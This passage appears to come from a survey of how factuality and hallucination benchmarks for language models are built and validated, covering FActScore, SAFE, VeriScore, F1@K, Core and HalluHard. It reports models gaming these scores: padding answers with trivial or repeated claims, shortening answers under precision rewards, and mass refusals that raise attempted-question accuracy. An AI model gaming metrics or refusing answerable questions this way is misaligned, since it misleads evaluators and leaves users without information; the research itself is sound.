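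Cancellation also doesn't help a reader who wants to know which sentences to distrust. On the first biography, 15 of Judge B's 40 warnings would be false alarms, and it would miss 15 real errors. Nor does cancellation help in training, because a model rewarded for claims that the judge accepts can learn to make the kinds of false claim that the judge wrongly accepts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a training method that uses a small Llama model to check claims for the reward but the stronger GPT-4o for the final evaluation, so that the final score doesn't come from the judge used in training.

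*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a factuality measure should not be judged by whether it ranks systems as people do. The paper tests judges on individual answers, using a language model to introduce errors and human experts to validate the changes. This shows directly whether a judge detects a particular false statement, although planted errors have the same drawback as in HaluEval.

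### SAFE and VeriScore

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It uses FActScore's prompt to split a response into claims, rewrites each claim to clear up vague references, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and searches for evidence on the rest.

According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If the sample is representative, SAFE's errors in disagreements amount to about 7% of all claims (24% of 28%). Its total error rate is higher, because the sample leaves out claims on which SAFE and the crowdworkers made the same mistake.

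Song and colleagues point out that this validation used only biographies, although SAFE's designers apply it to 38 topics. When they ran SAFE's relevance check on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. In an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles, SAFE dropped the construction dates of a castle given as an example.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which FActScore and SAFE would try to check. The model that extracts the claims sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns during extraction. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and gives the judge the titles and short snippets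 of up to ten results.

Three annotators compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. But their instructions were to choose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The comparison did not test whether VeriScore's verdicts on the claims are right.

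Annotators judged 320 claims by reading the same search results, and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so about 94% of the "unsupported" claims in this sample were inconclusive. When the researchers looked further into 15 inconclusive claims, they confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, considered two too vague to check and couldn't settle the other 11. The fine-tuned open model they recommend for judging claims had an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels.

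Researchers still use VeriScore, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it on GPT-5, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version. Two studies from 2026 compared its verdicts with human judgments and got different results. One of them, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited training methods meant to reduce false claims and found that VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims.

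*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports that VeriScore and human annotators agreed on only 69% of claims about academic subjects, when chance agreement would have been about 58% (kappa 0.27). The 69% may be too high, because the annotators mainly used VeriScore's own search snippets as evidence. The disagreement was partly due to the subject matter, since the annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their kappa on whether claims were factual was 0.57 in the life sciences but just 0.06 in the arts and humanities. There is therefore better reason to trust an automatic score for a biography than for an essay on art.

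### OpenFActScore

FActScore's original software depends on commercial models, including an InstructGPT model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the software so that any open model can split a biography into claims and judge them. They tested four judges on the human-checked claims from the three systems in the original study.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
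|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

Gemma came closest overall, with errors of 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points. Their sum, 12.2, is about the same as for ChatGPT with passages in the original software (12.7). Olmo accepted far too many claims. Qwen was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, which again suggests that one good total can be luck.

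OpenFActScore's recommended set-up uses Olmo to split biographies into claims and Gemma to judge them. Its scores for ten older models correlated at over 0.99 with those of the original software, but they were much lower. GPT-4 got 50.1, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 from the two original versions. Gemma had slightly overestimated ChatGPT's score when people prepared the claims, yet the full set-up gave ChatGPT only 46.5. The biographies were of different people, but the researchers had sampled those people in the same way, so Olmo's splitting is a likely cause of the lower scores. OpenFActScore's scores are useful for comparing models but shouldn't appear in a table beside original FActScores.

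### Wikipedia or the web

Wikipedia has one article per person, usually written in plain declarative sentences, and researchers can keep a dated copy so that others can repeat the test. Min and colleagues' software uses the English edition from April 2023, so a biography that correctly reports a later event will get a lower score.

A web search can confirm recent events and minor details that Wikipedia omits, and it can cover people without an article there. But it returns snippets instead of whole pages, and the results change over time. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. VeriScore marked it unsupported because no snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period, though a historian might well be able to settle it.

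Identifying the right person is also harder on the web. Chiang and Lee consider a biography of a doctoral student who isn't in Wikipedia. A search might find a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications under the same name, and the checker would have to work out which belong to the same person before it could verify any claims.

The source used to check claims can change how models rank. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the training methods that produce long responses, and the ranking of the methods changed. Long biographies probably contain more true details that Wikipedia leaves out, which would make the Wikipedia score too low. They also give a web search more chances to confirm a claim with evidence about someone else,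 which would make the web score too high. Separating these explanations would require reading a sample of the claims on which the two sources disagree.

Comparing a model's scores across languages raises a similar problem, because the scores partly depend on how much Wikipedia's volunteers have written in each language. Most of the validation described here used English biographies and English Wikipedia. *Embedding Trust* (2025) lists Multi-FAct as a multilingual version of FActScore, but a checker in any language can confirm only what its source contains. If a politician has a long article in Indonesian and two sentences in English, an accurate biography would score well against the Indonesian edition and badly against the English one. Checking translated claims against several editions would reduce this gap, though translation can introduce mistakes.

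Specialised sources can replace Wikipedia for other kinds of text. In a small trial, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise ten research papers on language processing and checked the claims against an archive of papers in the field. The software scored the summaries at 73.6% and the researchers scored them at 66.2%, an error of 7.4 points, similar to the errors on biographies.

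## How length, omission and trivial claims change the score

A model's factual precision can rise without any gain in factual knowledge if the model declines prompts about obscure people, writes shorter biographies, or pads its answers with safe and repeated facts.

### Declining the obscure names

Suppose a test covers 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones, and a model gets 80% of its claims right about the famous people and 20% about the obscure ones. If it writes all 100 biographies, its FActScore is 50%. If it declines to write about the obscure people, FActScore leaves those prompts out of the average, and the score rises to 80%.

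Declining may well be the right choice, since few readers want a biography that is 80% wrong. But the new score covers people who are easier to write about accurately, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model that answered every prompt.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that the developers of KnowRL, a training method meant to reduce false answers, measured accuracy only over the questions a model attempted. On 500 short-answer questions from SimpleQA, training raised this score from 2.00% to 5.71%, but refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and correct answers fell from nine to two.

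### Equal precision, more false statements

Min and colleagues used their software to score 12 models on biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. If 70% of the claims were supported in both cases, a GPT-4 biography would contain about 43 supported claims and 18 unsupported ones, and a ChatGPT biography about 26 and 11. The two models would get the same score, although a reader would learn more from GPT-4 and also form more false beliefs.

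Precision also doesn't measure what a biography leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short text on Mary I of England whose claims could all be true, but which describes how she lost her place in the line of succession without describing how she regained it and became queen.

They recommend reporting the percentage of prompts a model declined and its average number of claims alongside FActScore. This takes no extra work and would reveal both problems above, but it doesn't settle whether a model with higher precision and fewer claims is better.

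Their released code also has a length penalty. According to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a setting called gamma, 10 by default, lowers the score of a response with fewer than 10 claims. A model could therefore cut its biographies from 40 claims to 12 without penalty. The penalty also does not deal with refusals.

### F1@K

Wei and colleagues, who designed SAFE, proposed a measure called F1@K that combines precision with a target number of supported claims, K. VeriScore uses it too. For a response with T claims, S of them supported,

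precision = S ÷ T

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A response with no supported claims scores 0.

When K = 64, a response with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.375, so its F1@K is about 0.51. A shorter response with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a higher precision, 0.9, but a recall of only 0.14, so its F1@K is about 0.24, less than half that of the longer response.

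F1@K can also encourage guessing. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K)

Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. That threshold is about 26% for the response that scores 0.51 and 12% for the one that scores 0.24. Once a response has K supported claims, another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of existing claims that are supported.

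The choice of K can reverse a ranking, as the same two responses show.

| K | 24 supported of 30 | 9 supported of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Researchers don't agree on how to set K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the models' responses to a type of prompt. *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target. Under either definition, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

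In practice, K may affect scores more than rankings. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same biographies from six models with values of K from 5 to 29, taken from different groups of models. The untrained model's score fell from 0.442 to 0.331 as K rose, but the order of the six never changed. Five of the models wrote biographies of similar length, so K affected those five in much the same way. Small differences were more sensitive to K. When the researchers added one model to the group, K rose from 20 to 23, and the only meaningful gain from any training method was no longer statistically significant.

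F1@K did penalize the sixth model, which was trained with a method called FAITH. FAITH uses short reference answers in training, and it cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. This model had the highest precision of the six (0.37, against 0.35 for the untrained model), but its F1@K was about 0.04, against 0.37 for the untrained model.

The "recall" in F1@K is only a count of supported claims, whichever they are. The biography of Mary I could reach the target with details of her childhood and still not explain how she became queen. Measuring real factual recall requires a list of the facts that a response should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) presents a benchmark, GAMUT, that works this way. A judge model marks each item on the list as met, partially met, missing or contradicted, and each group of items gets the score

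(met + ½ × partially met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partially met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

With ten items, a response that meets six and omits four scores 0.60, while one that meets seven and contradicts three scores 1 ÷ 13, or about 0.08. The score penalises false statements heavily, but only if they contradict an item on the list. Like Du and colleagues' test, it misses other invented claims.

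### Trivial and repeated claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT to state obvious facts about the French footballer Adil Rami and repeat them in different words. ChatGPT wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. FActScore counts these as separate supported claims.

They then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write this way. One version of each model wrote trivial biographies and another wrote repetitive ones. The last column of the table gives the scores after applying Core, a filter they designed to remove trivial and repeated claims.

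| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition didn't help GPT-2 as much, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

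Core works between the splitting of a text into claims and the checking. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, so "Michael Collins was a pilot" would go if "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" stays. It also gives each claim a weight for how informative it is:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given only truisms)

The truisms for a biography include that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A claim that is 99% likely given the truisms has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core picks the set of compatible claims with the highest total weight and drops claims that the truisms already imply.

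Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained these models to inflate their FActScore, so the experiment shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary models do it. Core also has drawbacks. It relies on other models to judge whether one claim implies another, and it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. It still measures only precision, so an answer with a single informative, true claim would score 100%.

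Ordinary models produce some padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of each model's biographies, excluding the model that wrote three words. One model wrote that it had no information on a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels they checked.

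### Why longer answers are less accurate

Shorter answers can score higher even when a model isn't padding or cheating. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For things other than people, such as viruses, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

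This is a small decline. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were still correct. A reader of the short version would have avoided some errors but missed far more true statements.

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. One is that early errors lead to later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested. They changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from 1942 to 1943, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was unaltered. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect disappeared after that. The altered facts were mostly details, however, and confusing the subject with someone else might cause more errors.

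Another possibility is that models become less accurate because they have already written a lot. The researchers had GPT-4o write a section on each person's early or personal life, at various lengths, followed by 200 words on their career. Precision in the career section stayed between about 92% and 93% however long the first section was.

The remaining explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic got 400 words and 88.3% when each got 200. Other pairs of topics showed similar differences. These results support the explanation, but the study covers only one model and did not examine its internals to see what it knew.

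Length doesn't explain every difference between models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts. QwQ 32B made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5 32B (27.3 against 21.9) but had lower precision (38.3% against 51.4%), possibly because it wrote more. DeepSeek R1, however, did worse than DeepSeek V3 on both measures, with 27.0 supported claims against 30.7 and a precision of 44.7% against 55.0%.

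Shortening responses does not reliably improve precision either. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that a model trained to prefer the shortest of several responses made very few claims but still had poor precision on FActScore.

### Training on factuality scores

When developers use a factuality score as a training reward, a model can learn to exploit the score's weaknesses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that models rewarded only for precision learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer that states one fact correctly has the same 100% precision as an answer that states 50 correctly, and it is far easier to produce.

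The paper's main experiments use a reward with three parts, based on VeriScore's counts of supported claims (S) and all claims (T):

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three parts cover precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ weight the last two. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations. The table's win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

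| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

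Here the precision reward didn't reduce the number of supported claims. A likely reason is that the reward adds 1 to the denominator, so one correct claim out of one earns only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 earns 0.98. But the answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

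Adding the reward for detail produced the best precision and the worst win rate, so choosing a model by factuality scores alone would have meant picking the least helpful one. The relevance reward fixed this, with precision less than two points lower than under the precision-only reward.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* could not reproduce these gains. Precision on biographies rose by only about one point, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But that study used about a tenth of the original training steps and a lighter form of training, so it doesn't show that the full method fails. It also tested four other methods on the same base model, and none gave a substantial improvement.

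Developers can also reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a reward that combines a checklist of facts with an estimate of whether each claim is true. The checklist is drawn from facts that the original model stated correctly, so the reward discourages omitting them.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A judge model compares the whole response with documents from the web and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

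On its own, this reward favours saying as little as possible. A response with ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of passing, has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of earning the reward. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of passing halves that to about 30%, and even a claim that is almost certain to pass lowers it slightly. A penalty for departing too far from the original model's behaviour counteracts this. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

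The results for Qwen3-8B were much better with a suitable penalty. The table compares the binary reward with a VeriScore reward and with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of more and less factual responses. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers a model gives to general requests.

| Training | Unsupported claims in biographies | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
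|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs | 66.9% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The skill tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why training preserved these skills.

With training, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5, while readers lost almost no correct information. F1@K also improves, from about 0.35 to 0.51 when calculated from these averages with K = 20.

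Training made the model better at leaving out claims it was likely to get wrong, but didn't add to its factual knowledge. When it had to answer questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. A stronger model may gain less, because it makes fewer false claims and has more true ones that it could wrongly leave out.

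## How well these benchmarks predict factuality in open-ended writing

Most people ask chatbots for explanations, advice and reports. A low hallucination rate on SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA or biographies is useful to them only if the model also makes few false claims in that kind of writing. In most studies that compare models across tasks, models that do well on one factual task tend to do well on others, with many exceptions. Hallucination rates vary so much between tasks that a model's rate on one is a poor guide to its rate on another.

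### The same fact, alone and in a longer answer

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš tested whether models that get a fact right on its own also get it right in a longer answer. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half with many readers and half with few, and had a language model write five factual questions about each. They then gave sixteen open models each question separately and all five combined in a single prompt.

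Nearly all the models were more accurate on separate questions than in long answers, though most got only 30% to 50% right in either format. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was either right both times or wrong both times. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since a model that got 45% right in one format and 40% in the other would match on 51% of the facts even if the two results were unrelated. Accuracy on short answers therefore predicts accuracy in long ones, but for about a quarter of the facts a model was right in one format and wrong in the other.

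In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The later questions may have been harder, and asking the same questions alone would show whether they were. Models also got 57% of facts right after four correct answers in a row, but only 24% after three wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to errors leading to more errors. The subject could also explain it, because a model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about something well known. When Zhao and colleagues planted errors in biographies, the effect disappeared after the next claim, which is also evidence against errors strongly affecting the rest of the text.

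The 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than today's best. The long prompt was also a list of questions. A model that writes freely can leave out facts it is unsure of, so it might make fewer errors than the models did here.

### Model rankings across tasks

Another approach is to rank the same models on two tasks and compare the orders. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

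Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on short questions and on prompts that call for an answer of at least a paragraph, both written from Wikipedia articles. Their published scores give a rank correlation of 0.62 between avoiding wrong short answers and making supported claims in long ones. With so few models, the true figure could be from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Refusals explain some of the exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B had the fourth-lowest error rate on the short questions it attempted, but ranked tenth for the accuracy of its long answers. It declined 83% of the short questions but only 23% of the long prompts, and the short questions it declined presumably included most of those it would have got wrong.

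Song and colleagues used VeriScore to rate 16 models on six kinds of long text, with 50 prompts for each kind. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the models' scores.

| Prompts | Rank correlation with biographies |
|---|---|
| Questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five | 0.84 |
| Questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians | 0.81 |
| LongFact, a set of questions written by GPT-4 | 0.80 |
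| Passages to continue from recent non-fiction books | 0.73 |
| Prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.51 |

Biography scores are worst at predicting scores on the shared conversations, which are the prompts closest to ordinary use. Mistral 7B (version 0.2) came first on the conversations and eleventh on biographies. But 15 of the 16 models scored between 41 and 55 on the conversations, so chance could easily have changed the order. The other correlations may overstate how well biographies predict factuality, because the models ranged from a tiny Gemma to GPT-4o, and almost any factual test can separate models that far apart. Biographies would probably be less useful for choosing between two leading models.

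In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o had a lower error rate than gpt-5-main on biography prompts without web search, but a higher one on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing. Browsing may have caused the reversal, but anyone who chose between the models by biography score would have picked the one that made more errors in use.

Training can also change one kind of score without the other. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports on versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with different rewards. KnowRL, which uses rewards from short questions, left accuracy on two short-question sets almost unchanged but lowered precision on biographies from 35% to 28%. A reward designed for long answers barely changed precision on long answers, but accuracy on the short questions of TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, partly because the model declined to answer more of them. Each version had only one fairly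 brief training run, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

### Large differences between tasks

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. In three of the tasks the model should refuse, for example when asked to describe a meeting between two historical figures who were never alive at the same time. The table covers the other six and gives the average share of items in GPT-4's responses that were hallucinated. An item is a claim, a software package, a list entry or, in the yes-or-no task, the answer itself. The correlations come from the paper's rounded "utility" scores, which also penalise refusals.

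| Task | GPT-4's hallucination rate | Rank correlation with biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | 3% | 0.73 |
| Write a Python program that uses existing packages | 4% | −0.07 |
| Simplify a text | 5% | 0.77 |
| Write a biography | 13% | – |
| Count and list the things that meet a condition | 63% | 0.95 |
| Answer yes or no, then justify it | 86% | −0.34 |

GPT-4's hallucination rate varies widely by task. The 13% figure is about four times its error rate in summaries and less than a sixth of its error rate on the yes-or-no questions.

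Ravichander and colleagues conclude that no single domain is highly predictive of the others. This holds for the tasks as a whole, but biographies predict three of the other five fairly well, and the two low correlations have particular causes. On the task that tests for invented packages, all 14 models had low rates (0% to 7%), so they differed little. The other task asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a large number is prime, and the model must answer before doing any working. The right answer is "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to all the rest, so a weak model can do well if it happens to favor the right answer for each type of question. RedPajama 3B, one of the worst at biographies, had the lowest error rate on this task.

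Biographies can also make a model seem less factual than it is in general use. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that web evidence supported 35% of the claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies, but 62% of those in its answers to general requests for information. A likely reason is that many of the people in FActScore are obscure.

### Subjects without a Wikipedia article

SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and FActScore's biographies all concern subjects that Wikipedia covers, but people also ask about local businesses, new products and their own colleagues. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes WildHallucinations, a 2024 benchmark that tests long answers about real-world subjects, many of which have no Wikipedia article. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildHallucinations showed models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia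 article.

Most of the extra errors about obscure subjects are probably real. Some could be true claims that were counted as errors because claims about obscure subjects are harder to confirm, but when Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence of the unsupported claims about obscure people, they could confirm only a few.

Fan and colleagues also used the same question templates to ask models about real but little-known artworks and research papers and about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure subjects leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A model can therefore do well on a test with invented subjects and still make up details about a real but obscure museum or scholar.

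### Memorised questions

HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have been public since 2018, including the answers to their development questions, which most researchers use for testing. A model may have seen these questions and answers in training, a problem called contamination. In a closed-book test, a model is supposed to rely on facts it learned from sources like Wikipedia, so having seen the test question with its answer gives it an unfair advantage. In a grounded test, a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to read the paragraph it is given.

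Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, argues that fixed datasets of multi-document questions are open to contamination, and cites evidence from other benchmarks. On contaminated parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, models could exactly reproduce hidden text 52% to 57% of the time. In another study, a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on leaked benchmarks after training on reworded test questions that standard filters did not catch. Contamination can therefore raise scores a great deal, but the paper does not measure how much it has raised them on HotpotQA or SQuAD 2.0.

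Training on questions similar to the test questions raises a model's score even if no test questions have leaked, as it did for Sekharan and colleagues' fine-tuned models on SQuAD 2.0. A developer who includes SQuAD 2.0's training questions in a model's general training could produce a similar improvement that doesn't carry over to other documents.

A small biography test illustrates how hard it is to prove memorisation. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 20 biographical items. Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, got all 20 right, although it answered only a third of a set of trivia questions correctly. They suspected that the items overlapped with its training data, the Pile, and excluded the result from their main analysis. Overlap is a reasonable explanation, but the items may also have been easy, and 20 correct answers out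 of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 86%. The Pile is public, so searching it for the items could help settle the question.

### Conversations, citations and web search

Web search makes questions about a single fact much easier. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the questions are faulty. On LongFact, OpenAI's GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% even without search.

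HalluHard is designed to be closer to professional use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One question asks how survival analysis, a statistical method, handles incomplete observations. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. The prompts require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

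A judge model takes up to five cited claims from each answer, finds the sources on the web and reads them, including PDFs. It labels a claim a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In programming, the judge instead labels a whole response a hallucination if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

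| Model | Average | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
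| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |

GPT-5-thinking's average of 64.8% on HalluHard is far higher than the 3.7% error rate OpenAI reported for the model's biographies without search. Most of the gap probably comes from how each defines an error. OpenAI counted false claims, whereas HalluHard also counts true claims that the cited source doesn't support. Without search, a model has to remember which paper or guideline contains each detail, which is much harder than remembering the detail itself.

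With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions that had a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims, and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the search tools, because models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. These models have been superseded since the paper appeared in February 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

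In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. In programming, the rates fell because follow-up questions tended to concern smaller problems. A test with one prompt and one answer can't detect these changes.

These results depend on an automated judge. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This is good agreement for such a difficult task, but the sample was small and covered only one of the four subjects.

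Newer and larger models generally did better on HalluHard, as they do on simpler tests. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Simpler tests can therefore help identify which models are stronger, while greatly underestimating how often their citations fail.

### Text with few checkable claims

Claim-based measures assume that a text consists mostly of checkable statements. Song and colleagues counted the verifiable claims in GPT-4's responses and found 2.08 per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in answers to shared ChatGPT prompts and 0.03 in stories, or about one claim in a story of average length (34 sentences). For a letter of advice, a hallucination rate may cover only the background facts and omit the advice.

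The claims in explanatory writing are also harder to check. They averaged 12 words in answers to Explain Like I'm Five questions, compared with 7 in FActScore's biographies. One claim in Song and colleagues' data is that Germany is keeping its competitive edge as the world changes. Economists could reasonably disagree about this, and a checker that finds no direct statement of it will mark it unsupported.

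Padding answers with supported but irrelevant claims is also a bigger problem outside biographies. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* removed such claims, precision fell by 11 to 15 points on general requests, far more than on biographies, though this drop is probably an overestimate too.

For specialist questions, even choosing what to check takes expertise. Norman and colleagues wrote 64 questions about voting and medicine with the help of a political consultant and a physician. One is "Can I register to vote on election day in California?", and the answer is in the state's rules. Another describes joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers and asks whether the person has psoriatic arthritis. No one could answer that from an encyclopedia article, and a good answer would mention other possible causes and the need for an examination. The researchers argue that a hallucination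 measure isn't valid in such fields unless experts help design it from the start.

### The case for the older benchmarks

Realistic tests take a lot of work to check. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed about ten hours to check ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. A program can compare thousands of SQuAD 2.0 or HotpotQA answers with the references in seconds. Even checking a biography by hand cost Min and colleagues only $4.

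Anyone can also rerun a public test. Norman and colleagues argue that developers need tests they can repeat privately while building a model, or they will use public contests instead. They cite a research team that submitted 200 models to a contest's scoring system in 2015, more than all the other entrants combined. With that many attempts, a team can improve its score partly by luck.

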